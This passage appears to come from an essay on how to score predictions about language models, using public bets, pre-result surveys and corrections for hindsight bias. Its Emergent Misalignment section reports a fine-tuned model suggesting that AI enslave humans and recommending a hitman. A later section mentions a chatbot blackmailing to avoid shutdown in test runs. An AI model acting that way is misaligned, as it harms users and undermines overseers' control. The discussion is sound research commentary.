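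Alexander answered in *Open Thread 390* that his post had already admitted most of this. The post showed GPT-4o failing to draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key. He suspected that the model was losing track of a long prompt, as a person would after hearing it once, but said he couldn't prove it. He also said that GPT-4o did just as well on new prompts of about the same difficulty as the leaked ones.

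Marcus's own article supports Alexander on that last point. It reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which wasn't one of the famous five prompts. Marcus contrasts the old prompts, which GPT-4o passed, with his new ones, which it failed, but the new ones were also harder. They had more figures, and five-legged dogs are rare in pictures. Someone who holds the middle reading of "autocomplete", the lasting bias towards common cases, could fairly say they expected trouble with the dog. To tell whether GPT-4o failed because the prompts were new or because they were harder, one would need new prompts with the same number of objects and relations as the old ones. Marcus is right about mastery, and the ten tries per prompt strengthen his case.

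He also offered Alexander a new bet that failures like these will still be easy to find in December 2027, because of "limitations inherent in LLMs". This prediction has a date and a reason, which is more than his 2020 lists had. He didn't define "easy", but he said that finding half a dozen clear failures had taken him less than an hour, which could serve as a measure. A scorer could give him an hour with the best model of December 2027 and count the clear failures he finds.

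Vitor conceded too, but complained about how Alexander had treated him. Alexander had slightly changed the terms to suit what the models could do, and had posted the early claim of victory, the retraction, an apology and the final claim without consulting Vitor. Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised. This also matters for scoring, because a bet's wording deserves more trust than a critic's list only if both sides have approved it. The 2025 post says that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for people, whereas the 2022 post describes the robot as a demand that wasn't in the original bet. The safest source for the terms is what both sides wrote on the day they set them.

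Whether the result counts against the parrot metaphor depends on who used it. Vitor's quoted comment doesn't mention parrots. Alexander brought the phrase in three years later, when he summarized what other commenters had said. The bet is therefore a failed prediction for Vitor's view that a program without a world model can't put objects where a prompt says, but it shouldn't count against everyone who uses the parrot metaphor.

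### What the odds reveal

A person who risks $a$ dollars to win $b$ dollars, and who wins with probability $p$, comes out ahead on average only if $pb > (1-p)a$, or

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. In the image bet, each side risked $100 to win $100, so it was one half for both. If they were betting to win, Alexander thought success was more likely than failure and Vitor thought the opposite, but either might have been 51 per cent confident or 99 per cent confident.

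Uneven stakes tell us more about one side and less about the other. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage published a bet on ten tasks. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Brundage's break-even probability is

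$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 0.91$$

so he should accept only if he is at least 91 per cent sure. Marcus needs only a 9 per cent chance that AI falls short. He could expect to lose and still find the bet attractive, and an update to the post duly warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

Both men have promised to give away their money whoever wins, so each really risks only the choice of charity. The stakes are still ten to one, but a mistake is less painful, and Brundage may also have accepted poor odds for the sake of a public test of his views. At one stage, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. If they were right, Brundage should expect to lose about $16,000.

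Other uneven bets involve the same guesswork. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* sets $5,000 against $25,000, which implies a break-even chance of about 17 per cent for a crash by the end of 2026. If both sides were betting to win, the stakes show only that one put the chance above 17 per cent and the other put it below. A scorer could grade the bettors much more precisely if each also stated a probability.

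### Counting the ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage bet on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do. Seven of them are to follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, learn almost any new video game within hours, write legal briefs without made-up cases, produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are to write a Pulitzer-quality book, write an Oscar-quality screenplay, and make a Nobel-calibre discovery, all "with little or no human involvement". Brundage wins if AI does at least eight, so he could win without the book and the screenplay only if AI does everything else.

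In his post of 2 September 2026, Marcus put the number solved so far at "approximately zero". This is one bettor's opinion, and others have counted more generously. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, judged at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps do the reading task. It also credits Marcus with correctly predicting during 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the ten by the end of that year. That prediction is better evidence of his expectations than the ten-to-one odds are.

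Marcus's count is also three months old, and there have been relevant results since. Later in September, GPT-6 Astra used its own memory features to get its nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Those games are much simpler than most that people buy, but the result bears directly on the fourth task. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in the proof language Lean, and that independent mathematicians had run it through several checkers by the next day.

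A discovery of that size would seem to settle the ninth task, but the task has a clause about human involvement. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that a gifted mathematician guided the work for months. He adds that he has heard of no new techniques in it, and the task requires a "paradigm-shifting" discovery. The proof also makes the tenth task look much closer to being passed, though that takes a perfect score on 20 published papers from different areas.

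The judges will decide all this, but their question differs slightly from Marcus's. They will ask what is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if nobody has tried to make a system perform it. The bet will have the same winner whether seven tasks count or none do, so a scorer should record the number of tasks as well as the winner.

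### Badly chosen milestones

The bettors may not know what their milestones measure. In April 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a post that put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30 per cent. They offered to bet that at most one of seven things would happen by a set date. Four were test results: over 80 per cent on every subject of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, over 90 per cent on the MATH competition problems, over 80 per cent on hard programming problems, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad for secondary-school students. The others were a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware, a robot that could handle the dishes as fast as a person, and a Tesla that drove 100,000 miles with less than one major mistake.

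Two people accepted the bet. One risked $500 to win $500, with a deadline at the start of 2026, and the other risked $1,500 to win $500, with a deadline at the start of 2030. Matthew Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the first deadline.

Barnett had already reviewed each milestone and found nearly all of them poor choices; only the dishes still seemed good to him. Guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, and the trend suggested that models would reach 90 within a few years. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, but when he read the problems, he estimated that about 80 per cent needed little more than plugging numbers into a formula. The previous record of 6.9 per cent had come from a version of GPT-2, so it was a poor guide to what larger models could do. On the programming test, wrong code could pass.

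So he lost, and took the result on MATH as evidence that the test was easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. Shortly after making the offer, he had written that he expected AI to pass all these benchmarks well before it could transform the world, so this explanation was not entirely an excuse made after he lost. He also moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. A scorer should record a clear miss on the seven milestones, and a much smaller one on the view that led him to offer the bet.

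The odds of the 2030 bet also caused confusion. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25 per cent chance of winning to break even, and Barnett said openly that he expected to lose. One commenter pointed out that someone who accepted the original claim's probability of 30 per cent had no reason to take the other side at even money, let alone at odds that required a 75 per cent chance of winning. Another noted that even a certain winner would earn only 33 per cent over nearly eight years, or under 4 per cent a year, and that the money would be worthless to anyone who had died. Barnett was surprised that so few people accepted, but on these terms the lack of takers is hardly evidence that people didn't believe what they said about AI.

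### Looking for something to disagree about

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on the dangers of AI, have argued for years about whether powerful AI will arrive abruptly or through steady, visible growth. In late 2021 they tried to find an event that one of them expected and the other didn't. Yudkowsky named events he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or companies spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't expect those either, at least not in time to settle a bet. They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

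What they ended up with was the Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold in one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. Both thought it would probably not happen. Starting from equal trust in the two men, a gold medal moves us to

$$\frac{0.16}{0.16 + 0.08} \approx 0.67$$

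in favour of Yudkowsky, and no gold medal would have moved us to $0.92/(0.92 + 0.84) \approx 0.52$ in favour of Christiano. Christiano expressed the same thing as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky, or about an eighth of a bit for himself.

He also wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from about 30 to 50 per cent. But he warned that the result would be weak evidence about the deeper dispute, because automated theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in it, and the two of them were optimistic about similar methods. He thought the bet mostly tested his hunch about a field he had never worked in.

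In July 2025 OpenAI reported a gold-level score on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) says the experimental model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Even then, the wording of the forecasts mattered, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8 per cent was for an AI built before the contest. Christiano explained this on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the forecast, which resolved to yes with his agreement. One reader commented that by then they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

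People who explain language models with rival metaphors should expect the same difficulty. Someone who uses the simulator metaphor and someone who uses the blurry-copy metaphor might search for a week and find only a benchmark on which one says 40 per cent and the other 30. The search is still useful, because if they find no disagreement that will resolve within five years, both sides can stop claiming that the news confirms their metaphor.

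### The price of five metals

The best-known bet between two world views was between the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who argued that a growing population would outrun the planet's resources, and the economist Julian Simon, who thought that people would find ways round any shortage. In 1980 Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials for a ten-year bet. As Voronoi recounts, Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they put $200 on each. If the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich owed $576.07 because the metals had lost nearly 58 per cent of their real value. Unlike the yes-or-no bets on AI, a bet on the size of a price change measures how wrong the loser was.

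Ehrlich paid but wasn't persuaded. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows quotes him as saying that the bet "doesn't mean anything". He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is going well as he passes the tenth floor. The resource that worried him most, he said, was the planet's capacity to absorb what people do to it, which metal prices don't measure.

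Ehrlich had a better case than most people who lose bets. Our World in Data calls the bet a poor test of the two views, because ten years of mineral prices reflect neither. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, which discusses that analysis, notes that Ehrlich would have won in some decades and Simon in others, and that the five prices changed surprisingly little over more than a century. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* agrees that the result depends on the years and the materials, but finds that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900.

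If Ehrlich's view gave a 60 per cent chance of higher prices after ten years and Simon's gave 40 per cent (both numbers are invented), Simon's win would move an undecided person only from 50 to 60 per cent in favour of his view. That is much weaker evidence than the fame of the bet suggests, though Ehrlich couldn't fairly dismiss it, since he had chosen the metals himself and accepted a bet he would have been happy to win.

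Simon and Ehrlich could have reduced the role of luck by betting on more materials and several dates, though a bettor may die before a very long bet is settled. People who use rival metaphors for language models can settle their bets sooner. They can bet a few dollars on each of fifty unpublished tasks, repeat this with new tasks every six months, and publish their probabilities alongside the stakes.

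## Asking for predictions just before results are published

Bets on language models can take years to settle, and people with rival views often can't find anything to bet on. Researchers with an unpublished result can collect forecasts within days by describing the experiment to people who don't know how it turned out and asking them what they expect. Nobody can adjust these forecasts to fit the result, which is published soon afterwards.

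Asking only about the true result would give it away. Suppose a respondent thinks a strange result has a 5 per cent chance. They also guess that a team that got it would run a survey half the time, while a team that didn't would ask about it only one time in twenty. Just being asked then raises the respondent's probability to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.34$$

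Researchers mix the true result with false ones that sound about as likely. A colleague who doesn't know the true result should write the false ones, because researchers who know it may make them too dull. The false results also show whether respondents find everything surprising.

### Insecure code and the survey

Jan Betley and colleagues ran a survey of this kind before they released *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. In their experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 6,000 requests for code. In each example, the assistant replied with code that contained a security hole and didn't mention the hole (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*).

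The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as one would expect. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take, recommended a hitman to someone tired of their husband, and said that AI should enslave humans. Across eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

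Several variations narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become malicious. The effect mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class on computer security. Models also became malicious when they were trained on number sequences written by a model told to be evil, which included many numbers like 666.

Owain Evans, who supervised the research, described the survey when he announced the result. Researchers who hadn't heard about the experiment read a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The team had found the effect by accident. According to Betley, they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own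 behaviour, and these models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values.

The survey was useful almost immediately. One commenter wrote that the result was straightforward, since the team had deliberately trained the model to work against its users. Evans replied that the researchers the team surveyed had not expected it. The commenter then said he disagreed with those researchers. A survey can't settle that disagreement, because it records only the views of the people who took it.

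The survey was also small. Evans calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Respondents rated how surprising the results were, and "highly surprising" might mean a 1 per cent chance to one person and 15 per cent to another. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, takes the answers as evidence of an alarming gap in our understanding of alignment. That seems fair for the field as a whole, but an overall verdict can hide a minority who expected the result. We would want to know if even one respondent in twenty had used a metaphor that led them to expect it.

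Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the effect. He then offered the explanation that fine-tuning changes the assistant's character and that, given what the model has read, a generally nasty assistant is more likely than one that is malicious only in Python. This may well be correct, but it is accommodation, as is the later claim that the result supports the simulator metaphor.

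People could still make real forecasts about the follow-up experiments. Soon after the release, Colin Fraser, a commentator on language models, speculated that the fine-tuning had reversed what OpenAI taught GPT-4o in post-training. A base model has had no post-training, so on this view the same fine-tuning shouldn't make it malicious. Around the same time, a blogger asked Claude 3.7, which put the chance that the effect would appear in a base model at 85 per cent. Betley and colleagues later found the effect in the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder, though they had to place their questions inside the code of a web application because the fine-tuned base model answered everything with code. Claude's forecast was right, and the result counts against Fraser's guess.

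The writer janus, who introduced the simulator metaphor, predicted that stronger models of the same type would show a stronger effect. GPT-4.1 came out that April and gave misaligned answers about half the time. The prediction came true, but it shouldn't count in favor of the simulator metaphor, because janus argued from what a model "compresses together", which sounds more like the blurry copy metaphor.

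### When researchers report their own surprise

Instead of running a survey, most teams just say that the result surprised them. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word and dealt with the rhyme only at the end of the line, so they expected to find two parallel processes at the last word, one for making sense and one for rhyming.

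The researchers write that they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They found that the model had activated words that rhyme with "grab it" before it began the second line, and that it then wrote a line that led to one of them. When they suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

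As informal reports go, this is a good one, because it describes a definite mechanism that the researchers expected and didn't find. But they published it together with the result, without a date or a probability, and surprise makes a finding sound more important. Suppose that 90 per cent of teams that really expected the opposite would say so, and that 30 per cent of teams with no firm expectation would say the same. If we start out undecided, the report moves us to

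$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.3} = 0.75$$

that they really expected the opposite. (Both percentages are invented.) TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* gives the same account of what the researchers expected, but this adds little if it came from the researchers themselves. A dated research plan would be much better evidence.

Even if we believe the report, it covers only a few people at one company. Their guess resembles what many people mean by "autocomplete", but they don't say they used that metaphor. Others might have expected planning, since some researchers argue that learning to predict text trains a model to plan whole sequences. A scorer can record a low-weight miss for the view that a model which writes one word at a time doesn't plan ahead, but should not count it against people who use the autocomplete metaphor. Teams also tend to mention their surprises and skip the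 results they expected, so readers can't tell from such reports how often the teams predicted correctly.

### Sorting the forecasts by metaphor

To compare metaphors, a survey has to record which one each respondent uses. This question should come before the description of the experiment, because otherwise people may pick the metaphor that suits their forecast. Respondents should choose from written descriptions of how each metaphor can be read, such as the middle reading of "autocomplete", rather than from bare names, and say how much they rely on each. They should also give a reason for each forecast. A forecast explained by "we saw this in our lab last month" should not count in the metaphor's favor.

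The possible results need numbers too. For the insecure-code experiment, a survey could have asked for the probability that at least 5 per cent of the answers to the eight questions would be misaligned after each kind of training:

| Training | Misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, GPT-4o | About 20 per cent |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user asked for | Few |
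| Numbers written by a model told to be evil | Some, mostly when the question looks like the training examples |
| Insecure code, base model | Many, if the question is part of a program |

Someone who thinks of the model as an actor might reason that only a malicious character would slip security holes into a beginner's code. They would then expect malicious answers elsewhere, but not after training on the version in which the user asks for the holes. Someone who takes "autocomplete" in the strong sense, that the model has learned only surface patterns, might expect changes in the code and nowhere else. We can't use these predictions as evidence now that we know the results, though they would have been very useful in January 2025, before the results were published.

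The number of respondents is easy to work out. If individual forecasts within a group typically differ from the group's average by 25 percentage points, and each of two groups has 50 people, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$25 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{50}} = 5 \text{ points}$$

so a real gap of ten points would usually be visible. But everyone forecasts the same experiment, and a thousand respondents still give us only one result to score against. Ranking the metaphors would take dozens of experiments.

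The teams shouldn't choose these experiments by how shocking the results are. If researchers run a survey only when they have a bizarre result to announce, metaphors that lead people to make cautious or sensible predictions will score badly, and any metaphor that leads people to expect bizarre results will score very well. A laboratory could avoid this by promising, before it has any results, to run a survey for every experiment of a certain type.

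When people choose their own metaphor, differences in their forecasts may come from the people rather than the metaphor. Users of the simulator metaphor, for instance, may forecast better because they spend more time talking to models. A survey can test the metaphor itself by assigning the readings at random, giving some people none, and asking the rest to reason from the one they got.

### The Social Science Prediction Platform

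Social scientists already have a permanent site for such surveys, the Social Science Prediction Platform. Researchers post a description of a study, and anyone who signs up can predict the result. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt launched a trial version in 2019. DellaVigna had noticed that people call a finding obvious when they would have said the same about the opposite finding. By mid-2026 the site had 442 active forecasters and 76,313 predictions about 150 studies.

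DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024, of which 66 had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects were larger. For example, if forecasters expect three programmes to raise school attendance by 10, 20 and 30 points, and the true gains are 2, 4 and 6, they have the order right, but a forecast of no effect would have been closer every time. A survey about language models also needs a simple forecast of this kind for comparison, such as "fine-tuning changes only the behaviour in the training examples".

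Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the field of the study didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. If the same holds for language models, a survey doesn't need to be limited to specialists, and confident respondents shouldn't get extra weight. That is uncertain, because most forecasts on the platform are about the size of an effect, whereas the insecure-code experiment found a kind of behaviour that few people had considered. The platform's forecasters also overestimated the effects of the treatments, while the researchers in Evans's survey underestimated the effects of the insecure code.

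DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that the same people tend to do well from one study to the next, and they identified a group of "superforecasters". This is a problem for tagging, because a metaphor could score higher only because three or four gifted forecasters happen to use it. To check for this, the scorer can give everyone some questions on unrelated subjects and compare people who did equally well on those.

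The form of the question has a smaller effect. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt varied it at random in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (2020). Most changes made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range. A survey that asks what share of answers will be misaligned should therefore show everyone the same scale. In *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt also asked people to predict what their own study of the platform would find.

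### Two theories of consciousness

Advocates of a theory have to defend their answers afterwards, unlike forecasters in a survey. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of neuroscientists, got the leading advocates of two theories of consciousness to agree on their predictions before anyone collected the data. This is probably the most thorough attempt of its kind.

According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it through a wide network in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a network affect one another as a whole, and its advocates expect to find this network mostly at the back of the brain. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik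 and colleagues, 2023) sets out what each theory predicted and which results would support or challenge it. Advocates of both theories endorsed these predictions.

In the first experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up symbols for between half a second and a second and a half. Researchers who belonged to neither camp measured brain activity in three ways, including with electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the results:

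| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can one read off what the person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex too | Best at the back, and the front adds nothing | Face or object: both areas. Direction of a face: clearly only at the back. The front added nothing |
| How long does the activity last? | Short bursts at the front when the picture appears and when it vanishes | At the back, as long as the picture is visible | Some lasting activity at the back. At the front, a burst at the start but not at the end |
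| Which areas synchronize? | The front and the areas for faces or objects, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | Neither, on the measure agreed in advance |

The missing burst was the biggest problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although the same method found it elsewhere in the brain. The biggest problem for integrated information theory was the missing synchronization. The successful predictions count for less, because other theories make some of them too.

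The advocates responded in statements published with the article. Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who support integrated information theory, accepted that the results didn't support their prediction about synchronization. They thought this was quite possibly because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also pointed out that the consortium had loosened the agreed rule for choosing electrodes. The consortium itself reports both facts. Boly and her colleagues still concluded that the results supported their theory overall.

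Stanislas Dehaene, who supports workspace theory, accepted that some results challenged it but didn't consider the challenge insurmountable. He argued that participants never needed to notice when a picture vanished, so they may have stopped thinking about it before then. The prediction in the 2023 protocol, written before the results came out, was a burst at the end only "if this offset is consciously detected". The experiment didn't directly measure whether participants noticed the offset. Ferrante and colleagues reply that the change from a picture to a blank screen was a clear change in what people experienced, and that the workspace should have registered it somehow.

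Because both sides had agreed to the predictions in advance, neither could deny having made the prediction that failed, and both had to name a specific fault in the test. Researchers can check for those faults. Dehaene suggests making the end of the picture more interesting, for example by having the object disappear behind a screen. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice, where researchers can place electrodes more freely.

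Neither side gave up its theory, though, and the agreement hadn't required that. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that the predictions were new but peripheral, because getting from either theory to a particular brain area takes many auxiliary assumptions. An advocate can therefore give up the claim about the brain area and keep the theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged this and declined to name a winner. They had set what would count as a pass or a failure on each prediction, but they say the field still needs a formal way to combine the results.

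Users of rival metaphors could also agree on that formula, and each side could list its excuses in advance so that the experimenters can test them. Suppose researchers repeat the rhyme experiment on a new model. Someone who expects no planning might say that a familiar couplet doesn't count, because the model may remember how it ends. The researchers would then write new couplets and search the training data for close copies. If the other side says that a small model might be too weak to plan, the two sides would agree on the model's size before anyone looks inside it.

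## Rating old statements when the raters know the outcome

The advocates of the two theories of consciousness had signed off on their predictions, so nobody had to guess what they meant. Most people who use metaphors for language models have left only essays, talks and posts in ordinary words. To score these, raters have to decide how strongly the wording commits the writer to a prediction, and by then they usually know what happened.

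### Experiments on hindsight

In the early 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of the start of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. He asked how likely each of four endings was: a British victory, a Gurka victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some students read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the endings as true, with a different ending for each group, so most of these students read a false one.

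Fischhoff's 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), reports experiments in which students read accounts of events and judged how likely each ending was. In one version, students who hadn't read an ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff also used accounts of a near-riot in Atlanta and of two therapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

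In a second experiment, he asked students who had read an ending to answer as if they didn't know it. The average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked them to guess what other students, who hadn't read any ending, had answered, and the rise was 8.7 points. Neither instruction reduced the effect significantly. The third task resembles rating an old essay, where the rater has to work out what someone who didn't know the result thought would happen.

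Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had read that the British won gave more weight than the other students did to the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Similarly, a rater who knows that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail will notice the line about self-protecting machines in a long paper on role-play.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to give probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). Later they unexpectedly asked 119 of the students to recall their numbers. When asked after two weeks, 67 per cent of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. When asked after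 three to six months, 84 per cent did. The tendency to remember giving lower probabilities to events they thought hadn't happened was weaker and less consistent.

As a result, the students remembered few surprises. About 10 per cent of the events they had originally given no chance did happen, as far as they knew, but hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than 30 per cent did. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence cites the experiment and adds that intelligence analysts, too, rarely seem very surprised by the events they follow. Someone who says after a strange result that their metaphor had led them to expect it may therefore be sincere, but a scorer should still ask for the dated text. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the danger as a past that seems free of surprises, followed by a future full of them. People who don't notice that a result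 surprised them have no reason to change the metaphor they used to predict it.

Roese and Vohs's *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject, but attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, in FORRT's database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 people, found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, while an attempt with 431 people in Brazil found none. In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff also found hindsight bias when people judged the results of scientific experiments, which is closer to our case. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of that study, which succeeded with 608 people and a smaller effect of 0.40. A scorer should therefore expect some bias but shouldn't subtract nine points from every rating.

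Warning the raters doesn't seem to help much. *I knew it all along* describes another of Fischhoff's experiments, in which the bias persisted after he told people about it and asked them to avoid it.

### Turning words into probabilities

Paul Lehner and colleagues proposed a way to score vague forecasts in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* (2012). They define events that anyone can check. Readers of a document then state what probability its author seems to give each event, and the researchers score these inferred probabilities as if the author had written them down. They tried the method on fourteen documents about politics.

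In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues remarked that a suitably prompted chatbot will play the science-fiction machine that attacks humans to protect itself. A checkable event might be that, by the end of 2025, researchers publish a test in which a leading chatbot uses blackmail to prevent its own shutdown in more than half of the runs. Five readers who don't know the result might infer probabilities of 15, 20, 30, 40 and 70 per cent, which average 35. (These numbers are invented.) If the readers know that the chatbot used blackmail in 96 runs out of 100, and Fischhoff's third experiment is any guide, the average will be nearer 44, and the role-play metaphor will score better than it should.

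More readers wouldn't solve this. The five answers have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the standard error of their average is about

$$\frac{22}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 10 \text{ points}$$

With a hundred readers, it would fall to about 2 points, but the nine points of hindsight would remain because the readers share them.

Raters who know the outcome tend to favor vague writers, whether or not the event happened. When people learn that something didn't happen, they tend to think it was less likely, so they also infer that the writer doubted it. A writer who published a number can't benefit from this, because raters don't have to infer how likely the writer thought the event was.

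Readers also need the option to answer that a text is irrelevant to the event. Otherwise they will write down their own opinion, and the scorer will record it as the metaphor's prediction. "Irrelevant" would often be the right answer for the definitions and warnings in the parrot paper.

### A protocol for the raters

To infer a probability, a rater needs the old statement but not the result. To decide whether the event happened, a rater needs the result but not the statement. Two separate groups can therefore do the two jobs:

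1. Two people with opposing views turn each statement into checkable events, including some that didn't happen, and write a reversed version of the statement.
2. The scorer removes the author's name and other clues to who wrote it, but keeps the date.
3. At least ten raters who don't know the results infer the probabilities. Half see the original statement and half see the reversed one.
4. Other raters, who see only the list of events, decide which of them happened.
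5. The scorer publishes every rating, with a measure of how well the raters agreed.

Removing the writer's name from each statement helps keep raters from grading the person's reputation, but many readers will recognize a phrase like "autocomplete on steroids". After the rating is finished, the scorer can ask raters who they think wrote each statement and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different ratings.

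Hiding the outcome is harder, because related knowledge can also bias raters. In the 2023 study *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found that people's memories of their estimates shifted even when they had learned only the true values for other objects in the same domain. So a person who has never heard of the blackmail test but uses a 2026 chatbot every day is not an unbiased judge of a claim from 2020. For obscure results, the scorer can measure the bias as Fischhoff did, by giving some raters an outcome and others none.

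The reversed statements help to correct for whatever bias remains. Let $p$ be the average probability of the event that raters infer from the original, and $q$ the average they infer from the reversed version. If the statement is clear, the two should be far apart. If $p$ is 0.60 and $q$ is 0.55, the words hardly matter and the raters are mostly reporting their own views. Now suppose that hindsight adds the same amount $b$ to both averages. If the reversed version commits its writer exactly as strongly in the other direction, we can estimate what the original implied by

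$$\frac{(p + b) + 1 - (q + b)}{2} = \frac{p + 1 - q}{2}$$

and $b$ cancels out. For example, if the unbiased averages are 0.70 and 0.30 and hindsight raises them to 0.79 and 0.39, the formula still gives 0.70. The correction is only approximate, because Fischhoff found that an outcome report had more effect when the outcome had seemed unlikely.

A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

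$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how much the raters differ on the same statement and $D_e$ is how much they would differ if someone shuffled all the ratings at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If alpha is low, the average rating says little about what the author meant.

### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

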